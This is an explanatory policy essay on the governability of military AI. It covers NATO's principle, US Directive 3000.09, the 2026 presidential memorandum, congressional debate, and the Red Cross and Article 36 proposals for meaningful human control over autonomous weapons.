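# Appropriate human-machine interaction and the governability of military AI

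## What the governability principle says and the terms it relies on

An AI system is governable if people can direct it, notice when it behaves in unintended ways, and stop it. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) made governability one of six Principles of Responsible Use in its 2021 artificial intelligence strategy. The other five are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, and bias mitigation. According to NATO's published summary of the strategy, the principles apply to all types of AI application at every stage of their life. Governability therefore applies to software that schedules truck repairs as well as to a drone that carries a warhead.

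The principles are commitments by NATO and its members, and they do not change existing legal obligations. NATO calls them a baseline and acknowledges that some allies have their own national principles. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, says that states began to write such documents because there was no legal framework specific to military AI and the interpretation of existing law was uncertain. Despite this uncertainty, NATO leaders pledged at their Ankara summit in July 2026 to adopt AI models and develop a shared "warfighting cloud", as Donmez (2026) reported in *NATO reaffirms alliance unity, collective defense in Ankara declaration*.

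### The four limbs

The governability principle is one sentence with four parts. Allies will develop and use AI applications "according to their intended functions", and must leave room for "appropriate human-machine interaction". It must also be possible to detect unintended consequences and avoid them, and to respond to a system that shows unintended behaviour with measures "such as disengagement or deactivation".

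The parts of the principle on detection and stopping have no meaning without the words about intended function, because behaviour is unintended only relative to some statement of what the system is for. NATO's reliability principle supplies part of that statement by requiring "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them. The statement is easy to write for software that recognises one class of radar, but much harder for a language model that a headquarters uses to summarise reports in the morning and draft strike options in the afternoon.

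Human-machine interaction covers all the ways people shape, supervise and intervene in a system, from its design and the limits on its mission to the operator's screen and controls. NATO calls for this interaction to be "appropriate" but does not define the word or set a minimum or test. Under this wording, either a commander who draws a boundary on a map before launch or an operator who confirms every shot might satisfy the requirement.

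The part on detection does not specify who or what must do the detecting, so it could be a person at a display or software that monitors other software. The part on stopping names two remedies, disengagement and deactivation. Disengagement means breaking off an action or engagement that the system has begun, while leaving the system on. Deactivation means switching off the system or one of its functions. The words "such as" make these examples, so other steps would also qualify. One is an override, in which an operator reverses a particular action or recommendation. Overrides matter for software that only gives advice, because it has no engagement to break off.

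### The American principle of 2020

NATO's wording closely resembles an American text adopted the year before. In February 2020 the US Defense Department announced five principles in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the last of which is "governable". The department was acting on recommendations in *AI Principles*, which the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, published in October 2019. The three versions have small but important differences.

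| | Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | US Defense Department, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Design and engineer systems to fulfil it | Design and engineer systems to fulfil it | Develop and use applications according to it |
| Human-machine interaction | Not named | Not named | "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| Detection | Detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption" | Detect and avoid "unintended consequences" | Detect and avoid "unintended consequences" |
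| Stopping | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | Ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | Ability to "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" |

The American principles cover the human role not under "governable" but under "responsible", which commits personnel to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The think tank CSIS read the Board's draft the same way in *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, taking "responsible" as the principle that keeps humans in the loop and "governable" as the one about avoiding unintended harm. The American "governable" principle is thus mainly a requirement on the machine. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said it means "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, as PBS reported in *Pentagon adopts new ethical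 principles for using AI in war*.

NATO's principles also mention judgment and care, under responsibility and accountability, but they name human-machine interaction under governability as well. An ally that follows the NATO text therefore has to consider both who answers for the system and how people interact with it while it runs. The difference between the NATO and US texts is limited, since a US programme office that builds a stop control must still decide who will use it. But a system that shuts itself down with nobody watching would fit the US wording, while it would fit NATO's only if someone argued that the appropriate amount of interaction was none.

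Whether a machine may shut down a misbehaving system was at issue during the drafting. An earlier version of the Board's text required only that systems be able to "disengage or deactivate" when they misbehaved. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* reports that some members thought this left too much to chance, and the Board added "human or automated". Breaking Defense (2019) took the earlier wording to imply software that could diagnose its own faults, which it judged beyond the AI of the time. It understood the amendment to mean that either a human or a machine could decide to switch the system off. The department then dropped the phrase. Shanahan attributed most of the changes between the draft and final text to lawyers, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). Neither the 2020 text nor NATO's settles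 whether a machine may make the decision.

The department now keeps its 2020 announcement in a historical collection, under a general warning that some contents may be outdated. This does not establish whether the principles still apply. A June 2026 US presidential memorandum on AI in national security uses related language, calling for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable and controllable", as Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*.

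### What NATO has added since

NATO revised its strategy in 2024 and repeated the six principles by name without rewording governability. The revision mostly adds material on testing. It envisages an alliance-wide network for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, with facilities able to determine whether an application can operate safely and in line with the principles. It also lists accountability in human-machine teaming among the issues that "merit NATO's attention", which implies that the 2021 text had not settled the issue. And it distinguishes narrow AI, built for specific tasks, from multi-purpose frontier or foundation models, whose "intended function" is hardest to define.

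In the published summary of a separate plan for autonomy, NATO applies the six principles to AI-enabled autonomous systems and makes its Data and AI Review Board partly responsible for putting them into practice. It also promises to align with guiding principles that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed in 2019. The CCW is a treaty with 128 parties, who decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. The guiding principles affirm that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to all weapon systems. The summary mentions managing "different levels of autonomy", but it contains no rule on how an operator should supervise an autonomous system or switch one off. NATO's published summaries make the meaning of "appropriate" no clearer now than it was in 2021.

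### Why a stop control is not enough

Suppose a warship's air-defence system starts to track an airliner as if it were a missile. The console has a red button for deactivating the system. It will save the airliner only if the operator can see from the display that the classification is wrong, has the authority to press the button without first finding the captain, and still has time to act when the doubt arises. Detecting the mistake is not enough on its own, since the operator also needs a means of acting on it.

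This is why the principle depends so heavily on human-machine interaction. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2022) describes the interface as the physical link between operators and an autonomous weapon, which they use to understand the situation, monitor the weapon and, if necessary, override or deactivate it. UNIDIR counts interaction during use as one of three practical forms of control. The other two are control over the weapon's parameters (what it may attack, how long it may run) and control over the environment of use (where, and with whom nearby). People exercise much of that control before launch, so it can still limit the damage when the radio link fails, but it cannot help with a danger that nobody foresaw.

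### One engagement from start to finish

The NATO-affiliated Command and Control Centre of Excellence asks at which positions AI-driven defence needs human intervention (C2COE, 2025). A hypothetical case illustrates the possible positions. A brigade is ordered to destroy the rocket launchers shelling a town, and it sends up armed drones.

The drones first have to find something. People have already decided the area and hours of the search, the kinds of object that count as targets, and the weapon on board. During the search, they can move the drones or call them back. The next step is identification. Software compares an image with patterns it has learned and reports a probable launcher, and a person can look at the video, ask for a second sensor or reject the match. Then a person or the software must select targets, since there may be four launchers and only two munitions. Software can rank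 the four, and a person can reorder the ranking if they know something the software does not, for instance that one launcher stands beside a clinic.

Approval is the decision that this attack on this target may go ahead. It is the natural point for a commander to weigh the danger to civilians, though a hurried commander may not. During the engagement, the munition is on its way, and a person can disengage it if the data link holds and the weapon can turn aside. A slow drone that circles before it dives may allow minutes for this, while an artillery rocket allows almost no time. Assessment comes last, when people examine what the strike hit and decide whether to strike again. If the recognition function misidentified a farm vehicle as a launcher, they can deactivate it across the whole fleet before it repeats the error.

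A plan for NATO's eastern flank divides the work in a similar way. Știrile ProTV, relaying *Politico*, quotes Major Ben Schiff, a US Army officer who manages the plan's data system. He would automate the dull parts of the flight, when drones cross the battlefield looking for targets, and leave people to decide what a drone strikes. One of his reasons is that the alliance does not have a million pilots. The plan also aims to replace the "kill chain", in which information travels from the front to a decision-maker and back, with a "kill web" that passes sensor data quickly to weapons and operators. People would still approve strikes, though they would presumably have more proposals to review and less time for each.

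### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the person's place in this sequence with three phrases. With a human in the loop, the system stops before the engagement and does not fire until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so it still fires if that person faints. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the engagement once the system is running.

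American doctrine appears to have moved between these arrangements. Mail.ru, relaying *Bloomberg*, reports that the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without a public announcement. The earlier doctrine had people initiating actions, while the new text describes systems in which AI can initiate them and people monitor. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. In June the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision, which is compatible with the new doctrine only if monitoring counts as judgment.

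The "loop" phrases are crude. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey that lists five types of human-machine interaction, from most to least human control. They propose that the type the law requires should depend on the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. The phrases also describe control over individual functions rather than a whole machine. Schiff's drones, for example, would search with little human input but strike only on a human decision.

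The most important distinction for what follows is between autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can veto an engagement. A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action for a person to decide on. Both can use the same recognition software, so the distinction depends on whether the software's output goes to a person for a decision or directly to the weapon's controls.

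AI and autonomy are also separate properties, as the Defense Innovation Board insisted, because some autonomous systems use no AI. NATO's principle applies to AI, so it covers decision-support software but may not cover a weapon that picks its targets by simple fixed rules. The Geneva talks, by contrast, concern autonomous weapons, not software that advises a person.

### Three rules of humanitarian law

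An attack must satisfy the rules of IHL whether a person or a machine selects the target. Three of these rules come up often in the debate over human control, and their standard treaty statement is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Deciding whether they are doing so often requires interpreting their conduct, which is harder than recognising the outline of a tank.

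Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The harm and the advantage are both forecasts with no common unit, and the value of destroying a given launcher can change within the hour.

Those who plan or decide on an attack have a duty to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty resembles the part of NATO's principle on stopping a system, but NATO's wording covers only a system that shows unintended behaviour. The law may require someone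 to call off a drone even when it is working exactly as designed, for example because a bus has pulled up next to the launcher it is targeting.

None of these rules states how close to the moment of attack a person must make the assessment, and governments disagree about it. There are also ethical and operational reasons for requiring human control, which SIPRI (2020), a study by the Stockholm peace research institute, discusses alongside the legal ones.

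### The three positions and what divides them

The United States asks for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, a standard that sets no fixed minimum of human involvement in each engagement. The phrase comes from a 2023 Pentagon directive, which the June 2026 memorandum ordered the department to update, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

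Many other states and campaign groups want meaningful human control, under which people must understand, limit and be able to intervene in a weapon's use of force. They usually also call for a treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters.

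The compromise is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase in a December 2025 draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. Under this phrase, the degree of control depends on the system and its use. Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) that the November conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding.

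Much of the dispute depends on questions that evidence can address. One is whether anybody can specify appropriate interaction precisely enough to test a system against it. If nobody can, a standard that varies with context may permit whatever a commander finds convenient. Another is whether supervisors exercise judgment or fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Automation bias would most weaken the case for meaningful human control, because requiring a person at the console achieves little if that person approves everything. A third question is whether an operator can stop a system in the time available. If operators usually cannot, the control that matters is the control people exercise before launch.

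The remaining question is who has the authority to stop a system. The operator and the commander are the obvious candidates, but a developer has also tried to limit how its technology is used. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic asked for contractual assurances that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon replied that the company must allow any use the department deemed lawful.

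## The case for leaving the level of human judgment to states and commanders

A government can oppose a fixed rule on human control and still think people should have a part in the use of force. The United States argues that existing law already binds whoever uses a weapon, and that the people who build, approve and command a particular weapon know better than treaty drafters how closely someone needs to supervise it. It has made this argument in Geneva for a decade. It has also turned the argument into a detailed public directive, so the American version is the easiest to examine.

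### Why "appropriate" has no fixed level

The argument starts from the claim that IHL already governs autonomy in weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a US working paper for the GGE's November 2017 meeting, called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons in armed conflict. The United States (2019) described IHL as a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons and added that internal reviews and tests are essential to putting the law into practice. On this view, a commander who launches a drone without good reason to think it can tell a rocket launcher from a farm vehicle has already failed in the duty to take precautions, and a treaty on autonomy would only repeat the existing prohibition.

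The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) applied this reasoning to the operator's role. It said the key issue was whether machines help carry out the intention of commanders and operators. On this view, the test is whether the weapon strikes what its users meant it to strike, and frequent human input matters only so far as it helps with that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the paper's explanation of "appropriate": "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of a single weapon.

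Leaving the level of human judgment to states and commanders is attractive because the time available for that judgment varies so much. A warship facing twenty missiles may have seconds for each interception, and could be sunk if an operator had to approve every shot. A drone over a town may circle for an hour before anyone has to decide whether a man on a roof is a fighter. No single minimum would both let the ship defend itself and protect people in the town. But a treaty could set different minimums for the two cases, so this argument counts only against a single rule for all cases.

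The United States also has a reason for speaking of "judgment" rather than "control". In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), the U.S. delegation said that the relationship between person and machine extends throughout a weapon's development and use, not just the decision to engage a target. The Congressional Research Service therefore concludes that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon, but does require people to take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

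That judgment can come very early. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the ways to use autonomy, selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. The commander approves a kind of target, a place and a period, and the weapon finds the particular targets. Much of the disagreement among the three positions is about whether this amounts to a human decision to attack those targets.

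The boldest claim is that more manual control can make a strike less accurate. In a companion paper that the United Nations (2018) circulated to the expert group, the US delegation asked governments to consider how autonomy could better protect civilians. The Congressional Research Service quotes the paper's central point, that automating target identification, tracking, selection and engagement can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. For example, a missile that homes in on a vehicle can correct its course until impact, while a gunner steering by a choppy video feed may hit a neighboring house. The United States added in 2019 that autonomy could help investigators examine possible violations and provide information about unexploded munitions.

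This argument is stronger against manual steering than against human approval. The homing missile gains its accuracy after somebody has picked the vehicle, so that accuracy is no reason to remove the person who chooses the target. To justify doing so, the United States would have to show that software chooses targets better than a person who has the same information and a realistic amount of time. A footnote in the companion paper cites articles about AI in medicine, including one on a robot that outperformed surgeons at cutting flesh, but a surgical robot doesn't face an enemy trying to fool it.

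### Other governments that reject a fixed rule

In April 2018, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiating new international law on fully autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). About two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for new law at that time. China told the campaign that it supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing or producing them. Russia and Israel still sided with the United States when the CCW's review conference met in November 2026.

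A shared refusal to negotiate is weak evidence of a shared standard. One government may reject a treaty because it trusts its own review process, and another because it wants no outside scrutiny of its weapons. Either objection is enough to block a treaty in a forum that works by consensus. The Russian and Israeli refusals therefore do not commit either country to anything like the American system of approvals.

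A government can also work within the Geneva text and read it loosely. Türkiye said in September 2026 that the text does not require constant direct control. On that reading, the United States would keep much of the flexibility it wants even if states adopted the text. The United States has also gathered support for a non-binding alternative, a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. The Congressional Research Service counted 58 states that had endorsed it by November 2024.

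### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest text known to be public is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). As the Congressional Research Service points out, US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, though many news reports have treated the directive as a ban. The directive sets conditions for building them and a procedure for approving them.

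The central rule of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state" but not this phrase. The rule is mainly about design, and no provision obliges a person to judge each engagement. Other provisions require the armed services to certify that operators are trained to exercise this judgment, and require anyone who authorises or operates the weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

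The limits of time and area are firmer. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Suppose the commander of the brigade hunting rocket launchers has limited its drones to one valley and two hours. A drone that cannot finish an attack within those limits must break off or get further input from the operator, and if the enemy is jamming its radio, it can only break off.

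This rule is the closest the directive comes to setting a minimum, because it applies to every weapon, whatever level of judgment is appropriate. But the commander chooses the valley and the two hours. The directive sets no maximum area or duration, so a commander who really intends a week-long search of a whole province can also meet the rule.

The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing clearly which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. These requirements make NATO's phrase about human-machine interaction somewhat more specific, although a clear deactivation procedure does not help if the signal cannot reach the weapon.

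The directive sets a stricter requirement for stopping weapons it calls operator-supervised, which by definition must let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Other autonomous weapons do not have to meet this definition, but those that use AI still need some means of disengagement or deactivation under the Pentagon's 2020 principle on governability, which the directive repeats in full. A drone built to fight without a radio link would presumably have to disengage or deactivate automatically.

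Testing must take place in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. It must include analysis of unanticipated behaviour, and engineers must test again after later changes to check that critical safety features still work. For weapons that go to senior review, developers must also show before fielding that they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This does not require zero error, and the directive rules out reading it as a demand for the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing.

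The directive excludes several kinds of technology, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Software that only proposes targets to a headquarters appears to be in the last group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would close this gap.

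### Which weapons need senior approval

The scrutiny a weapon gets depends on whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank possible targets and time its own shot. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can veto its choices.

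The definition of a target group therefore matters a great deal. The directive states that a general class of targets, or a specific type such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific target group, whereas a particular formation of enemy tanks does. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reads such examples as a hint that "any armoured vehicle" would be too broad, but the directive explicitly excludes general classes. The brigade's drones are semi-autonomous if they attack four launchers that the operator selected on a screen, but autonomous if they may attack any launcher of that model in the valley.

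Just Security does find a gap in what the directive says about the period after a target is selected. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that its reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may search for the individual tanks. A human chose to attack a formation that no longer exists, and the software would have to determine which tanks had belonged to it.

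Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials at two points, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. At the first review, the officials check the testing plans and the design, including whether it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they need a completed legal review and a demonstration that the weapon, its interface and the training allow appropriate human judgment. An approved weapon must go through the approval process again from the start if a substantial change to its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment takes it outside the original approval.

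Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or occupied installations against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
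- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

No exemption covers a weapon that selects people as targets by itself. This limit is meaningful, but it only determines who must approve such a weapon and does not prohibit it.

The word "intends" in the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is a weak point. Just Security reports that some weapons could already operate autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is Anduril's Altius drone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the drone can carry out a whole mission, but its operator must still decide whether to engage. Such a weapon could be fielded without senior review and later become autonomous through a change of policy alone. The directive forbids commanders from making that change without approval, but this safeguard depends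 on people following the rule because the weapon has no technical limit to enforce it.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review and approval in cases of urgent military need, but not the basic rule on human judgment or the general testing requirements. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The duty also applies to any successor directive, so the Pentagon cannot escape it by replacing Directive 3000.09. But the notice can arrive up to 30 days after the waiver, when troops may already be using the weapon.

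### Whether a standard without a minimum excludes anything

Critics of the American position say its main defect is that it may permit any level of human involvement, however low, because "appropriate" depends on the circumstances and the department that wants the weapon decides what they require. Just Security, which does not call for a complete rewrite, concedes that the American phrase has no formal or agreed definition. It adds that the rival phrase, "meaningful human control", is equally ambiguous. That is a fair criticism, but it does not answer the objection to the American position.

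The American reply is that review, testing and command responsibility supply the constraint. To take an extreme case, suppose a contractor offers a drone that would patrol a province for a month without a radio link and attack anyone carrying a rifle. Because the drone selects people as targets, the proposal would go to senior review. Lawyers would object that carrying a rifle does not make someone a combatant, testers would find that the drone would also attack shepherds and police officers, and the reviewers would ask how anyone could deactivate it. The proposal would very probably fail.

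It would fail, however, because it was unlawful and unreliable, not because no person was involved in the engagement. If later software could tell fighters from shepherds well enough to satisfy the lawyers and testers, and could shut itself down when it malfunctioned, the directive would not require a human to approve its attacks. Supporters of the American position think this is the correct result, because they see human judgment as a means to lawful and intended outcomes. Others think a human should make each decision to kill, and their objection that the standard omits this requirement cannot be settled by testing.

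There is little public evidence on whether the reviews constrain anything in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that when asked about particular weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any of them. The outlet's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still largely unforthcoming. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons, if any, the reviewers have turned down. Congress is better placed to know, because the law requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

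Command responsibility can be hard to assign. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is clear enough when the operator chose the target. In the case of the scattered tanks, however, it is uncertain, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then attacked those tanks unlawfully. The same official claimed that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". If that phrase has its usual meaning, the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts the claim.

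Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) casts doubt on whether the Pentagon will uphold meaningful safeguards, citing the Pentagon's rejection in February 2026 of Anthropic's limits on military use. The rejection is weaker evidence than it looks, because a department can refuse to let a supplier set its rules and still keep its own. But it does make what happens to the Pentagon's own rules more important.

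### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that, because AI capabilities change so quickly. The stated purpose is to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The update must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and preventing suppliers from disabling systems that troops depend on.

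The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable and steerable. It defines controllability as the capacity to monitor a system's operation and results and to take "corrective action as needed", and steerability as the capacity to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives. Together, these requirements largely overlap with governability.

The memorandum's definition of controllability does not specify who monitors and corrects the system, so software could do both. It also sets no deadline for correction, whereas the 2023 directive requires that operators of supervised weapons be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. A system would arguably be controllable in the memorandum's sense if an engineer could fix its classifier the day after it hit a bus. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, so it neither confirms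 nor withdraws the directive's central rule.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. By early December there were no known public reports that the Pentagon had issued the update or missed the deadline. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to US policy, but it may no longer be in force. By law the defence secretary must tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why, so members of Congress may know more than the public. The memorandum also provided for a classified annex.

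The update could tighten definitions, as Just Security hopes, or allow more autonomy. The targeting doctrine that the military revised in April points toward autonomy. It says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### Concerns in Congress

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the planned update. Gallego (2026) defended the 2023 directive as the core policy that keeps autonomous weapons within geographic limits, allows people to terminate their use and makes them robust against manipulation. He worried that the Pentagon would weaken it hastily, and asked in particular about any revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or reduces commanders' and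 operators' ability to exercise judgment. He did not ask for a treaty or a fixed minimum of human control.

His reasons are mostly military. Hastily fielded weapons could kill American or allied troops, or civilians in a country that hosts US forces, and the host might then restrict American use of its bases or airspace. An adversary therefore has a motive to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon into attacking the wrong people. A weapon that performs well in ordinary tests could still be vulnerable to such manipulation, which is one reason the directive requires tests against adaptive opponents.

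Gallego asked Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June. He wanted to know, among other things, how the update would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by decision-support software's recommendations, and whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory. He also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff working to reduce civilian harm. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS about a week later.

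Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys, and that the current text can adapt to new technology. His trust has some basis, because an unreliable weapon endangers the troops who use it. But a weapon that misses its target or hits its own side harms troops much more directly than one that kills civilians, so their interest in reliability protects civilians less well. Horowitz himself thought that Congress could usefully legislate to keep humans central to decisions about the use of force.

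Both chambers of Congress were drafting defence bills in 2026. The House committee's bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change". The Senate's version would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. It would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to NOTUS, the bill does not spell out what that judgment would look like, so the phrase would become law without a clearer definition.

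## The case for a legal requirement of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of a complaint that the British government had promised human control of weapons without defining it. In March 2013 a defence minister told Parliament that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, responded the next month in *Killer Robots* (2013). It cited a 2011 defence ministry doctrine note, which said that going from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires on the basis of its own sensors was "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. If the minister and the note were both right, launching the drone might be enough to count as human control. Article 36 asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks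 and to explain what that involved.

### The components of control

Article 36's first list set three requirements for meaningful human control. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and why the system has proposed a particular object as a target. Second, a person must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Setting some parameters for the mission is not enough, since nobody envisages a weapon that operates without any.

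*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), Article 36's memo to CCW delegates that November, introduced limits on time and place. Its main example was an artillery munition that searches a preset area for the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strikes the first object that matches. A tractor or a school bus might also match. The commander cannot prevent such a mistake once the munition is in the air, and so has control only through the target description, the size and position of the search area, and the short search time.

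By 2016 the list had roughly its present form. Article 36 (2016) asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for users, timely human judgement with the potential for timely intervention, and accountability that extends to those who produce and maintain the system. It also explained that time and place matter because, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that runs for longer or over a wider area is less predictable, and the commander's information about the area goes out of date. Because complexity matters too, a large stretch of open sea may allow more control than a small area on land.

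The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on what it meant. UNIDIR noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether the control was over the weapon, some of its functions or each attack. The difference matters in practice because an operator who can switch off a drone controls the drone, but may have had no say in what it just hit. Human Rights Watch (2016) took the phrase to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets.

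Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition want a treaty based on meaningful human control. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition worried that the Geneva talks had come to focus so much on legal compliance that they risked downplaying the broader importance of human control over force.

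### What the Red Cross would ban and restrict

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and works to protect victims of war, has the most detailed proposal. It has called for binding rules since 2021. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) wrote that it aims to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban them all. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), contains the full list of two prohibitions and a set of restrictions on every autonomous weapon the prohibitions leave lawful. The right-hand column below applies these rules to the hypothetical brigade that sends drones to find the rocket launchers shelling a town.

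| ICRC rule | Effect on the brigade's drones |
|---|---|
| Ban systems whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain | The commander must know what the software will treat as a launcher and how it may go wrong |
| Ban systems designed or used to target people directly | The drones may not hunt the launcher crews |
| Restrict targets to military objectives by nature | Launchers qualify, but a farm lorry that carries rockets for a day does not |
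| Limit duration and area | The commander must set both, but the ICRC gives no figures |
| Limit scale, including the number of engagements | The drones may make only a set number of attacks |
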